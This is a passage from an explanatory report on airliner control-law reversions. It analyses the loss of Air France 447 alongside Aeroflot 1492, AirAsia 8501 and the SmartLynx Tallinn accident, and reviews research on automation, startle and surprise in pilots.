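| 2:10:23 | 18 | The pilot flying adjusts the thrust; the aircraft is climbing at 6,000 feet per minute |
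| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left-hand airspeed is valid again, at 223 knots |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | Lasting stall warning begins at about 37,500 feet; the pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls back |
| About 2:11:06 | 61 | All three displayed airspeeds agree, at 185 knots |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns; the aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| 2:11:45 | 100 | The stall warning stops |
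| About 2:12:17 | 132 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down; the stall warning starts again |
| 2:13:32 | 207 | The aircraft nears 10,000 feet |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The recordings end on impact, with the nose 16 degrees up |

By 2:12, the angle of attack was about 40 degrees. The BEA thought only a very determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered at that point. The captain arrived too late to see how the stall developed, and both co-pilots said they had lost control and did not understand why.

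### What the pilots had to fly

A gust was disturbing the aircraft when the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft banked 8.4 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying responded with large roll inputs, some nearly from stop to stop. In alternate 2B, the variant of alternate law without air data, the stick moves the ailerons and spoilers directly, so the pilot needed to make only small corrections. In a simulation using the recorded inputs, BEA found that the pilot's corrections had kept the aircraft rolling.

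Pitch needed almost no correction because the stick still commanded load factor. In the simulation, the aircraft's pitch and altitude stayed nearly constant with no stick input. Flight 447's pilot instead raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds.

The false Mach number had just made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, so the pilot may at first have been trying to return to cruising altitude. This does not explain why he kept pulling back after the aircraft had climbed well above it. BEA suggests he may have been concentrating on the roll or following his earlier plan to climb, but it could not establish the reason. *Time to Reflect* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports that BEA investigators told a conference this was among the most puzzling parts of the accident.

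A climb of this kind uses up speed quickly. If thrust exactly balances drag, an aircraft that starts at speed v₁ and climbs through height h is left with

v₂ = √(v₁² − 2gh)

An aircraft that starts at a true airspeed of 461 knots and climbs 3,000 feet by trading speed for height loses 81 knots, slowing to 380. Flight 447 lost more than this because drag increased with the angle of attack and the engines initially produced too little thrust.

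Thrust was low because the crew had decided to slow down. The automatic thrust had reduced the engines' fan speed to 84% of its reference value, while level flight needed about 95%. When the automatic thrust disconnected, it locked the engines at the lower setting until a pilot moved the levers, which the pilot flying did 13 seconds later. The low setting made the loss of speed worse, but the climb, which was already steep by then, caused most of it.

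The stick gave the pilot no sign that the aircraft was slowing down, because under a load factor law he did not have to pull harder as speed fell. BEA thought this missing cue could have contributed to his failure to recognise the approaching stall. After the sustained stall warning began, autotrim responded to his continued pulling by moving the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute.

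The other co-pilot could not easily see how hard the pilot flying was pulling, because each pilot has a separate sidestick and the cockpit was dark. He noticed the climb from the instruments and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing.

### Messages, sounds and guidance

The flight control computers had switched control laws because they detected a sudden fall in airspeed, but no message on the ECAM identified this fault. The screen listed its effects, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust, and the list kept changing as new messages arrived. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger.

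The pilots noticed that their airspeed readings were wrong, and they had a procedure for this. If false airspeeds endanger the flight, the crew switches off the autopilot, flight directors and automatic thrust from memory, then sets a fixed thrust and pitch attitude, which is 5 degrees at cruising altitude. These settings keep the aircraft at a reasonable speed even without any airspeed reading.

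Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Both had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier, but at low altitude and with all three airspeeds drifting together, so no ECAM messages appeared. Air France pilots told the BEA that the exercise involved little or no surprise. On flight 447, the same underlying problem produced a stream of messages at night at 35,000 feet.

One of those messages, PROT LOST, overstated the loss of protections. This probably did little harm, because a pilot who took the message literally would have concluded, correctly, that the aircraft could stall. It is uncertain whether the pilot flying drew that conclusion. According to Rosenkrans, Sébastien David, who led BEA's human factors group, said investigators did not really know how far the pilots understood the change of law.

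The climb also set off an alert for leaving the selected altitude. It sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the sustained stall warning, 31 of them without a break. The crew could have silenced it with the Master Warning button, but that button was not lit. At 2:10:47, one pilot pressed the lit Master Caution button beside it, possibly to stop the noise.

At about the same time, the left-seat pilot tried to restore the airspeed on the other pilot's display by switching it to air data reference 3. Reference 2, which had been supplying the display, was about to recover, so the switch made the false reading last longer.

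The flight director may have done more harm. Its green bars guide the pilot up or down and left or right. The bars disappear when fewer than two air data references are valid, but the flight director stays on. Unlike the autopilot and automatic thrust, the bars return by themselves when two airspeeds agree again. On flight 447, they came back four times in the first 42 seconds.

Before the failure, the flight director bars had guided the pilot to stay at 35,000 feet. When they returned at 2:10:26, their target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, about the aircraft's climb rate at that moment. The target later changed to 1,400 feet per minute, and the bars stayed visible for most of the first minute of the sustained stall warning. According to the BEA's reconstruction, the bars could have led the pilot to hold the nose about 12.5 degrees up. A small label on the display showed the new mode,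 but neither pilot mentioned it.

The BEA considered it likely that the pilot tried to follow the flight director bars. The evidence is indirect, because he said nothing about the bars and the recorded data do not include their position. His first pull cannot have been a response to a climb command, because he made it while the bars were still set to hold altitude. The bars help explain why he kept pulling, particularly after the stall warning began.

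### The stall warning

The stall warning sounded twice in the first nine seconds, for less than a second each time, and the left-seat pilot asked what the sound was. The warning was correct, because the pull had raised the angle of attack above the threshold, but it should have lasted longer. The threshold depends on Mach number, and the blocked probes had probably made all three Mach numbers far too low. This raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle of attack, and stopped the warning.

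At 2:10:49, the aircraft was almost under control again. Its pitch had decreased to about 6 degrees nose-up, the pilot had stopped the rolling, and the angle of attack was just below 5 degrees. He then pulled back on the sidestick again, and a sustained stall warning began at 2:10:51. Buffet, the shaking that precedes a stall, probably started two seconds later. He selected full thrust and continued to pull back.

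This response resembles the procedure at the time for a stall warning just after take-off, which called for full thrust and a pitch attitude of 12.5 degrees. At 37,500 feet, the engines had too little extra thrust for this to work, and the crew could regain speed only by pushing the nose down. The co-pilots had practised approaches to a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning.

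The pilot may also have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. He later said he had the impression of high speed, and he reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pilots learn that buffet can occur at high speed as well as before a stall, although on an A330 it occurs only before a stall. The speed display, which has an arrow that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead from recent changes, may have added to the confusion. When the right-hand probe cleared, at about the time the stall warning began, the sudden jump from a false low speed to the real one looked like acceleration.

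No other display would have corrected this impression. The speed scale no longer marked the stall warning speed, because the computers had rejected the air data, and an A330 does not show its pilots the angle of attack. The crew therefore had a warning sound, a general warning light and the shaking of the aircraft to alert them to the stall, and neither co-pilot mentioned any of these.

After 54 seconds, the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angles of attack as invalid, because the airflow may be too weak to turn the sensors reliably. This prevents false warnings in normal operation. On flight 447, the angle of attack was so high that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots while the aircraft was dropping at about 100 knots.

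Pushing the nose down, the correct action, could therefore bring the stall warning back. When the pilot did this, the measured speeds rose above 60 knots, the angle-of-attack readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, he then pulled back, which silenced it. The warning started ten more times before impact. The intermittent warning made the situation harder for the captain to understand, but it did not cause the stall, and by then the chance of recovery was small.

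### Crews who survived the same failure

BEA compared the accident with 13 other flights on which A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise.

| | The 13 other flights | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest continuous loss of a valid airspeed from icing | 3 minutes 20 seconds | About 1 minute at most |
| Turbulence | Light to strong, according to the crews | Light |
| Stall warning | On nine flights | Yes |
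| Change in altitude | About 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents | A climb of about 3,000 feet, then the stall |
| Unreliable-airspeed procedure | No sign of its use | Not used |

The autopilot disconnected on all 13 flights. On 12 of them, the aircraft stayed in alternate law until landing, even after the airspeed readings recovered. Seven crews re-engaged an autopilot during the event. Two of those crews did so while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. The same weakness in comparing sensors affected the Lufthansa aircraft near Pamplona.

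The BEA also examined reports and statements from crews in 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. The crews rarely used the procedure for doubtful airspeeds. Some had trouble choosing a procedure because there were so many warnings, and others thought this one did not apply because they were certain their airspeeds were wrong. The crews noticed the stall warning, but it surprised them, and many considered it inconsistent with what the aircraft was doing.

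Nevertheless, all these crews kept control. Most held roughly their cruising pitch attitude or descended, which increased their margin above the stall. Alternate law nearly holds level flight by itself, so the crews could survive without identifying the fault or carrying out the procedure, as long as thrust was about right and they did not pull up for long.

One A330-200 crew did pull up sharply, on a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003. At least two probes iced over at 36,000 feet, and both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them all the way. The nose reached 13 degrees up and the angle of attack 10 degrees. But the crew responded to each stall warning by pushing the nose down hard. The load factor ranged from −0.26 g to 1.96 g over four minutes, while the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The pilot of flight 447 also reacted to a surprise with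 an abrupt pull, but continued to pull.

### Crew error and design

These comparisons make it difficult to blame the reversion alone. Other crews had the same change of law, often in rougher air or with a longer loss of airspeed readings, and landed safely. Without the sustained nose-up inputs, flight 447 would probably have been an incident and not an accident. According to Rosenkrans, David told the conference that a central lesson was how to respond when the autopilot disconnects in cruise, not the change to alternate law.

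But the reversion removed the protection that would have kept the pilot's error from stalling the aircraft. The angle-of-attack sensors still worked and could trigger the stall warning, but the control law no longer used their readings to limit the pilot's input.

Crew error is also an incomplete explanation if it means only these two pilots' mistakes. Nearly all the other crews had also failed to use the procedure, and many had doubted the warning. BEA concluded that another crew would probably also fail to react to the first stall warning. The long pull was much more unusual than these responses.

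The failure was classified as major on the assumption that pilots would first control the aircraft and then find the right procedure. The BEA pointed out that one surprise can prevent both steps. On flight 447, the pilots could not make sense of the messages while the aircraft was climbing and rolling and, without understanding the problem, did not find the procedure that would have stabilised the aircraft. Safety analysts therefore could not treat the two steps as independent defences.

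The earlier incidents could have exposed this weakness, but the aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, so Airbus, Air France and the regulators concentrated on the probes. They assumed that the procedure covered the remaining risk and did not notice how seldom crews used it.

BEA's two comparisons cover 28 separate events. With flight 447 included, one event in 29 ended in a fatal loss of control. That is not a reliable accident rate, because crews do not report every event and BEA did not study every known case. But even if the true number of events were ten times higher, about one crew in 300 would have lost control. This is well above the limit of one crew in 10,000 in the earlier example of a reversion that happens once in 100,000 flight hours.

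### What changed afterwards

The BEA made 41 recommendations, many of them about training, search and rescue, or flight recorders. It wanted airline pilots to practise flying by hand, approaching a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an angle of attack display, and to base probe certification on better measurements of high-altitude clouds. In its analysis, it questioned whether flight director bars should reappear automatically and suggested that a stall warning that works at any measured speed might be useful.

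In August 2009, EASA ordered airlines to remove the older model of Thales probe from A330s and A340s and to fit Goodrich probes in at least two of the three positions. European and US regulators later added ice crystals to the conditions that probes on new aircraft designs must withstand. They also made training in recovery from stalls and other upsets compulsory for airline pilots.

Airbus has developed backup displays for flying without reliable airspeed. The original backup speed scale uses angle of attack to show a green band for safe flight, with amber and red areas on either side. The crew must switch off all three air data references to see it, and Airbus advises against using it above 25,000 feet, so it was not suitable at flight 447's altitude. Newer versions can display an estimated speed as a number. These displays do not depend on the pitot probes, but they still need working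 angle-of-attack sensors.

### The trials

BEA does not decide legal responsibility. Rosenkrans reports that its director, Jean-Paul Troadec, complained that many people had expected it to. French judges separately investigated whether Airbus and Air France were guilty of involuntary manslaughter. They dismissed the case in 2019, but it later went to trial, and a Paris court acquitted both companies in 2023.

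On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that result and convicted Airbus and Air France. Airbus objected the same day, in *AF447 Flight* (2026), that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecution's position at the first trial. It announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews questions of law and does not retry the facts.

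## What do other reversion accidents add?

Surprise seems to explain other reversion accidents less well than it explains the loss of flight 447, whose pilots lost control within a minute of a sudden failure. An Aeroflot crew had 22 minutes to prepare for a landing in direct mode and still crashed. An AirAsia crew probably caused their own reversion. On a training flight in Tallinn, the pilots had already dealt with four reversions that day when a fifth failure left them without elevator control during take-off.

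### Aeroflot 1492: a landing with time to prepare

On 5 May 2019, a Sukhoi Superjet 100 left Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport for Murmansk with 78 people on board. Lightning apparently struck it about five minutes after take-off, as it climbed through 8,900 feet. The flight recorder registered simultaneous faults in two units that collect data for other systems. Australian Aviation's *Detailed flightdeck insight into fate of crashed Superjet* reports that the units had probably rebooted, which put the aircraft in direct mode. The autopilot disconnected, and a synthetic voice called out "direct mode" twice.

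The captain took over about five seconds later and decided to return. According to *SU95, Moscow Sheremetyevo Russia, 2019*, a summary of the interim report, the first officer told the controller which mode the aircraft was in, then read out the checklist for direct mode. The captain felt unready for the first approach and asked to fly a full circle to gain time.

The extra time did not make his flying more precise. Soon after the reversion, he moved the stick sideways more than ten times in 18 seconds to set a 20-degree bank, FlightGlobal reported from the investigators' preliminary analysis. During the circle, he strayed up to 60 metres from his altitude and banked as steeply as 40 degrees. The crew then began the approach without a landing briefing or the approach checklist, and continued through an 11-second windshear warning without discussing it.

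Close to the runway, the aircraft sank below the glide path and the captain added thrust. It reached 170 knots, 15 knots above the target. In direct mode, the effect of a given stick movement grows with the square of the airspeed:

(170 / 155)² ≈ 1.20

The aircraft therefore responded about 20% more strongly than it would have at the target speed. The captain pulled back to flare, then moved the stick between its forward and rear stops, holding it at each for a relatively long time.

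| Touchdown | Seconds after the first | Speed | Vertical acceleration | Stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 158 knots | At least 2.55 g | Fully back, then fully forward within 0.4 seconds |
| Second, nose wheel first | 2.2 | 155 knots | At least 5.85 g | Held forward during the bounce, then fully back just before impact |
| Third | 5–6 | 140 knots | At least 5 g | Fully back during the second bounce |

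The first bounce was no higher than six feet, but the pilot held the stick forward, which made the second landing much harder. That landing broke the pins that attach the main landing gear. They are meant to break above 3.75 g so that the gear can fold back without damaging the wing. At the third touchdown the gear could no longer absorb the load. The fuel tanks in the wing ruptured, and 41 people died, nearly all of them in the fire.

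The Interstate Aviation Committee, the Moscow-based body that investigated the accident, published its final report on 28 March 2025. According to Interfax's *SJ-100 crash at Sheremetyevo in 2019 caused by 'uncoordinated' pilot actions* (2025), the committee attributed the accident to the captain's "uncoordinated control inputs". The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists the contributing factors in English, and they go beyond the captain's actions. Aeroflot's training met the federal minimum but had not taught the crew to fly well enough in direct mode. The manuals were unclear about how to flare and how to correct a bounce. The captain had not trimmed the aircraft properly, even on the glide path. He also had a habit of pushing the stick forward during the flare, which the airline's monitoring had not caught.

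The investigators believed that the pilot's long struggle to fly accurately had added to his stress and left him determined to land immediately. If so, some of the 22 minutes made his situation worse. He might have used that time to practise trimming and small pitch corrections at a safe height, but only if he had first recognised that his flying was the problem.

According to FlightGlobal, Aeroflot and the Russian regulator, Rosaviatsia, both dissented from the report. Aeroflot argued that the technical documentation contained little about direct mode beyond advice to "smoothly control" the aircraft. It had discussed three earlier cases in 2015 and changed its simulator training afterwards. It also maintained that direct mode adds so much to pilots' workload that even regular practice cannot fully compensate. Rosaviatsia defended the content of the training programme, arguing that the pilots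 had not reached the standard it was meant to produce.

The investigators found that the captain's stick movements were much wider than on his earlier manual approaches in normal mode, but that other Aeroflot crews landing in direct mode had made similar "sweeping" movements. This weakens Rosaviatsia's defence, because a training programme that leaves several crews with the same difficulty is probably missing something. It does not settle Aeroflot's complaint about the aircraft, because pilots would also make wide movements if the Superjet were hard to land in direct mode. A comparison within one airline cannot separate a training problem from a handling problem.

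The manufacturer's parent company, United Aircraft, says the inquiry found no design flaws that would prevent the Superjet from operating. The committee nevertheless asked it to consider making reversions rarer, allowing a return to normal law, and reducing the number of failure messages, FlightGlobal reports. The committee also advised airlines to give pilots more training in direct law, including on other aircraft types, covering go-arounds as well as landings.

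Surprise cannot be the whole problem, though it may have unsettled this captain. The crew knew the mode, had the checklist and had time to read it, but they lacked the skill to land in that mode. An earlier or clearer alert would not have given them that skill.

### AirAsia 8501: a reversion the crew probably caused

On 28 December 2014, an AirAsia A320 cruising at 32,000 feet from Surabaya to Singapore stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 162 people on board. The Indonesian investigation report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), traces the events to a cracked solder joint in the unit that limits rudder travel. This limit protects the aircraft's structure at high speed. If the function fails completely, the limit stays at its last setting, so the fault posed little immediate danger in cruise.

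The same caution interrupted the pilots four times in less than 15 minutes. After each of the first three, the crew followed the instructions on the screen and used two buttons to switch the flight augmentation computers (FACs) off and on, one at a time. These computers control the rudder limit and help steady the aircraft in yaw.

After the fourth caution, the recorder data show a different pattern, which matches one from the same aircraft three days earlier. That day, an engineer on the ground had reset the FACs by pulling their circuit breakers, which cut the power completely. The captain of the accident flight, who was in the cockpit, asked whether he could do the same if the problem returned. The engineer replied that he could reset whenever a reset instruction appeared on the ECAM. The ECAM procedure was to use the buttons, not the breakers, but the captain could easily have taken the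 answer as permission to pull the breakers.

Nobody saw the breakers being pulled on the accident flight, and officials cited only "indications" from the recorder, according to Airwise's *Faulty Component, Crew Response Factors In AirAsia Crash*. The match with the earlier recording is still strong evidence that they were pulled.

The first FAC fault appeared at 23:16:27 UTC. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft registered faults in both FACs, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and normal law changed to alternate law. The second FAC came back after ten seconds, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law with the autopilot off.

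Meanwhile the rudder had moved two degrees to the left. This rolled the aircraft to a 54-degree bank, at an average of six degrees per second, in the nine seconds before either pilot moved a stick.

| Seconds after the reversion | Co-pilot's stick | Captain's stick | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Back, then right | No input | Banked about 54 degrees left |
| 11 | Fully left | No input | Bank has fallen to 9 degrees, then returns to 53 |
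| 19 | Mostly back | Moves for two seconds | Climbing |
| 34 | Mostly back | Has moved briefly again | Stall warning, which lasts almost without a break until the end |
| 45 | Fully back, until the end | Moves continuously, until the end | Nose about 44 degrees up |
| 49 | Fully back | Priority button pressed for two seconds | Nose 45 degrees up |
| 57 | Fully back | Moving | Highest point, 38,500 feet, banked 104 degrees left |
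| 119 | Fully back | Priority button pressed for five seconds | Falling, with an angle of attack of about 40 degrees |
| 231 | Fully back | Moving | Recording ends just above the sea |

When both pilots of an Airbus move their sticks, the computers add the signals, up to the maximum that one stick could command. With the co-pilot's stick fully back, a captain who pushed fully forward would only have cancelled the pull. Under a load factor law, the resulting zero signal would have commanded the aircraft to hold its present path, but recovering from a stall requires a sustained nose-down command.

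A pilot can disable the other pilot's stick by holding down a priority button, but must hold it for more than 40 seconds to keep priority after releasing it. The captain held his for seven seconds in total, so the co-pilot's stick soon became active again. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* also mentions an apparent miscommunication between the pilots.

Like a pilot on flight 447, the AirAsia co-pilot responded to a sudden roll with a long pull in alternate law. But on the AirAsia flight, ice had not blocked the airspeed probes, and KNKT found no sign that weather affected the aircraft. This kind of accident can therefore happen without false airspeeds.

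The captain had practised stall recovery in an A320 simulator, including in alternate law and at high altitude, but had not been trained on that type to recover from extreme attitudes.

KNKT also asked Airbus to help pilots manage repeated alerts, according to AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015). An A320 crew can already cancel a caution for the rest of a flight, but the manual reserves this for false cautions. The rudder caution was genuine, and the approved response cleared it for only a few minutes each time.

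### SmartLynx at Tallinn: four layers lost

On 28 February 2018, a SmartLynx Estonia instructor was teaching students to land an A320 at Tallinn. They were practising touch-and-goes, in which the aircraft lands and takes off again without exiting the runway. After each landing, the computers begin to return the stabiliser to zero, but the aircraft needs a different setting for take-off, so the instructor held the trim wheel to stop the stabiliser at the right angle.

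A clutch in the stabiliser's drive lets a pilot override the computers by turning the trim wheel, and three switches signal the override. On this aircraft, the switches worked only intermittently. The Estonian Safety Investigation Bureau's *Accident, Loss of Control with Airbus A320-214 near Tallinn Airport on 28.02.2018* (2019) found that the oil around the clutch was almost twice as viscous as it should have been, which probably changed the friction. Without a signal from the switches, the computers could not distinguish a pilot turning the wheel from a runaway stabiliser. The ELAC in charge treated the movement as a runaway and gave up pitch control.

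The faults put the aircraft in alternate law four times that day. Each time, the crew reset a computer in level flight and normal law returned. To avoid distracting the pilots during take-off, the aircraft did not display the fault messages until it reached 1,500 feet. This delay made it hard to connect the messages with a hand on the trim wheel. The instructor had doubts about continuing, but the manuals set no limit on resets.

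At 13:47, ELAC 1 failed again. Nobody reset it, and the crew flew for more than an hour with one layer of redundancy missing. A fault in one ELAC leaves the aircraft in normal law and sounds no chime, and none of the crew later remembered seeing the message.

| Computer | Why it stopped controlling pitch |
|---|---|
| ELAC 1 | Trim fault at 13:47, not reset |
| ELAC 2 | The same kind of trim fault, at 15:05:05 |
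| SEC 2 and SEC 1 | Disagreement between their two channels after a bounce |

The loss of the last two computers exposed a flaw in the paired-channel design. The channels in each SEC work out separately whether the aircraft is on the ground. If a main wheel leaves the runway for more than 1.02 seconds, a channel switches to flight mode for 20 seconds. The instructor had not armed the spoilers, which would have reduced lift and helped keep the wheels down, and on the final landing the left wheel bounced for about a second. Because the channels' clocks were not synchronised, one could time the bounce at just over the limit and the other at just under it.

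This did no harm while an ELAC controlled the elevators. When ELAC 2 failed and the SECs took over, one channel calculated elevator orders for flight and the other for the ground, and these orders can initially be in opposite directions. The monitors reacted as they would to a faulty valve. Both SECs received the same landing gear data, so they failed almost together. By 15:05:10, five seconds after ELAC 2 failed, the elevators had centred and the stick had no effect in pitch.

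Airbus had assessed the loss of both elevators and classed it as hazardous. Its test pilots had landed with only the mechanical backup and found the workload reasonable. But the safety assessment did not include the SEC problem, because software working as designed did not count as a failure. Airbus considered the condition extremely remote, so it trained pilots on the backup only in cruise.

The student pulled back to take off and the aircraft barely responded. Both pilots' displays showed the red message MAN PITCH TRIM ONLY, and a chime sounded continuously. The instructor took over and held the stick almost fully back for 14 seconds. The aircraft rose to 48 feet, then sank after he briefly reduced thrust and retracted some of the flaps. It struck the runway on its engines at 192 knots while the landing gear was retracting.

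The impact threw the nose up, and the aircraft climbed steeply. A safety pilot on a folding seat read the red message aloud 32 seconds after it appeared. The instructor started turning the trim wheel a few seconds later. The aircraft peaked at 1,590 feet, dived to 596 feet and steadied at about 1,200 feet as he learned to control it with trim and thrust.

This message was much clearer than the amber one on flight 888T because it was red and told the pilots which control to use. The instructor also had about 13,500 hours on the type. Better wording probably helps, but a pilot pulling on a stick near the ground may still not read it.

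The safety pilot changed places with the student and handled the radio. One engine was on fire, but the instructor kept both running for as long as possible while he flew by hand. The engines stopped on final approach, one at about 1,000 feet and the other at about 750. The instructor continued to trim while the safety pilot read out the speed, and the aircraft touched down 150 metres short of the runway. Its tyres burst and it veered off the side of the runway. All seven people survived, two with minor injuries.

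Airbus has since forbidden crews to reset an ELAC in flight after this fault, and it began changing the software of both types of computer. The Superjet investigators recommended that the manufacturer consider making normal law recoverable. The two approaches are compatible because restoring normal law is useful after a brief disturbance such as lightning, but repeated resets can hide a lasting fault.

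### What accident files leave out

Investigators studied these flights because they ended badly. The crew at Tallinn had treated the four earlier reversions as minor interruptions, and those reversions are on public record only because an accident followed. Fleet-wide counts of reversions, including uneventful ones, are hard to find.

The Superjet inquiry offers a small count. It identified eight earlier reversions to direct mode in the four years before the accident, none of which ended in a disaster like flight 1492. Including that flight, one reversion in nine was fatal. This is a poor estimate of the risk, because the investigators started counting only after the fatal one. The eight safe flights say little by themselves. If one reversion in ten ended in disaster, the chance of eight safe ones in a row would still be

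0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

If the true rate were one in 100, the chance would be 92%. Eight flights are too few to distinguish reliably between these rates. BEA's comparison of airspeed failures has more events but covers only one cause of reversion.

Comparison with safe flights also changes which factors seem to explain an accident. Other crews made wide stick movements like those on flight 1492 and landed, so the excess speed, the stick held forward after a small bounce and the failure to go around become more important. On the AirAsia aircraft, the rudder fault had occurred 23 times in the previous year, and the recorder shows one earlier flight with nine cycles of the fault and another with 13. The fault alone therefore explains little, and cutting power to the computers in flight explains much more, though it is unknown how many other crews had done so and recovered.

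Some of the missing evidence probably already exists. The AirAsia recorder held data from 74 flights, including the active control law and both pilots' stick movements. The Superjet investigators recommended that airlines statistically analyse how their pilots fly take-offs, flares and touchdowns. If airlines also analysed every reversion this way, they could measure how far each aircraft strayed from its path and how quickly the pilot corrected the deviation. Airlines would still have to ask the pilots what they thought had changed.

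## How well do pilots take over without warning?

When something fails without warning in a simulator, most airline pilots soon notice and keep control of the aircraft. But they respond more slowly than when they expect the failure, and they leave out steps they know. Many also have trouble working out what has gone wrong, even when they can still fly well by hand.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a person, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The process is probably behaving oddly by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but automation has removed the daily practice that maintains it.

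Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where an experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few well-judged actions. An operator who is out of practice overcorrects, and the process swings back and forth around the target. This adds work and makes the fault harder to find, because a strange reading could come from the fault or from the operator's last action. The pilot of flight 447 had a similar problem when his own corrections kept the aircraft rolling.

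Operators also need to know what the process is doing now, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to become familiar with the state of the process. A pilot in cruise has at least been watching the flight, but the FAA's guidance assumes the pilot will start to correct a failure four seconds after it happens.

Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously" instead of degrading gracefully, because automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. This conflicts with reversion in steps. Flight 888T supports the recommendation, because autotrim kept the aircraft level while the stabiliser moved to its limit. But alternate law is a form of graceful degradation, and it helped other crews survive the failure that led to the loss of flight 447. The two aims are compatible if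 the aircraft stays easy to fly but makes the loss of protection obvious to the crew.

Bainbridge drew on earlier research, much of it on plant operators, to argue that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Experiments with airline pilots have since tested parts of this argument.

### Startle, surprise and loss of situation awareness

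Startle is a mainly physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) points out that each can happen without the other. A pilot who expects a loud noise may still flinch at it, and a slow, quiet failure can surprise without startling. Surprise seems to be much more common. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) found 4,361 reports mentioning surprise in a US database of aviation incidents, and 583 mentioning startle.

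A pilot who has lost situation awareness no longer has a correct picture of what the aircraft is doing. This can happen after a surprise or without any feeling of alarm. The crew of flight 888T calmly waited for stall protection that could not activate, and they were surprised only when the aircraft stalled.

The startle reflex begins in the facial muscles within about 14 milliseconds, according to Diarra and colleagues. It disrupts simple movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and may impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise can last longer, because the pilot has to find a new explanation for what is happening before choosing what to do.

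Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to measure the effects of startle and surprise separately. In their study, 26 professional pilots flew eight short flights in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft. During each flight, they heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd or twice if it was even. Slower clicks suggested that they had less attention to spare. Clicks were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, but surprise had no significant effect of its own. The researchers suggest that their surprising events may have been too simple to need much rethinking.

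The effect of startle was small. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 0.2 seconds:

4 points × 49 ms = 196 ms

An engine failure slowed pilots' reactions by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, after the researchers had allowed for startle and surprise. Reaction times soon recovered after a lightning strike or a blank display, which required no correction, but stayed slow for the whole 28 seconds of measurement after an engine failure, a flap failure or a cargo shift. This was probably because the pilots were busy controlling the aircraft, although the experiment could not separate this from other differences between the flights. If so, a reversion that makes the aircraft harder to fly could take up more of a pilot's attention than its alarm does.

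### Familiar failures at unexpected moments

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment by Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots simulated emergencies in the form the pilots knew from training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies arose in ways they had not practised, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. Geven said this was because standard drills don't teach pilots to recognise the different forms an emergency can take.

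The release does not give error rates, and Landman and colleagues note that the experimenters did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. Landman's team did report such a check in their own experiment. They briefed 20 airline pilots on a standard stall recovery and had them practise it in a simulator. Each pilot then experienced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and half had the surprise stall first.

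In both the expected and the unexpected stall, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilots' knowledge. To set up the unexpected stall, the researchers told the pilots that the session had moved on to a study of sensory illusions. Just as the stall began, they asked each pilot to read a sickness scale next to the thrust levers. On average, the pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 for this stall, compared with 1.4 for the one they expected.

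| Measure | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected automatic thrust before other inputs | 11 of 20 pilots | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed the nose down before rolling level | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used nose-down trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Average height lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

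Fourteen pilots followed fewer of the four recovery steps when surprised, and none followed more. Every pilot still recovered, and surprise increased the height they lost by only about 12%.

The pilots were looking away from the instruments when the unexpected stall began. This probably explains part of the delay, but it explains the missing steps less convincingly, since they could see the instruments again by then. The low use of trim is especially relevant to reversions, because the captain of flight 888T also pushed forward without touching the trim wheel. But fewer than half the pilots used trim even when they expected the stall, so surprise was not the only problem. The pilots had practised only briefly, and Landman and colleagues could not rule out that surprise would affect fully trained pilots less.

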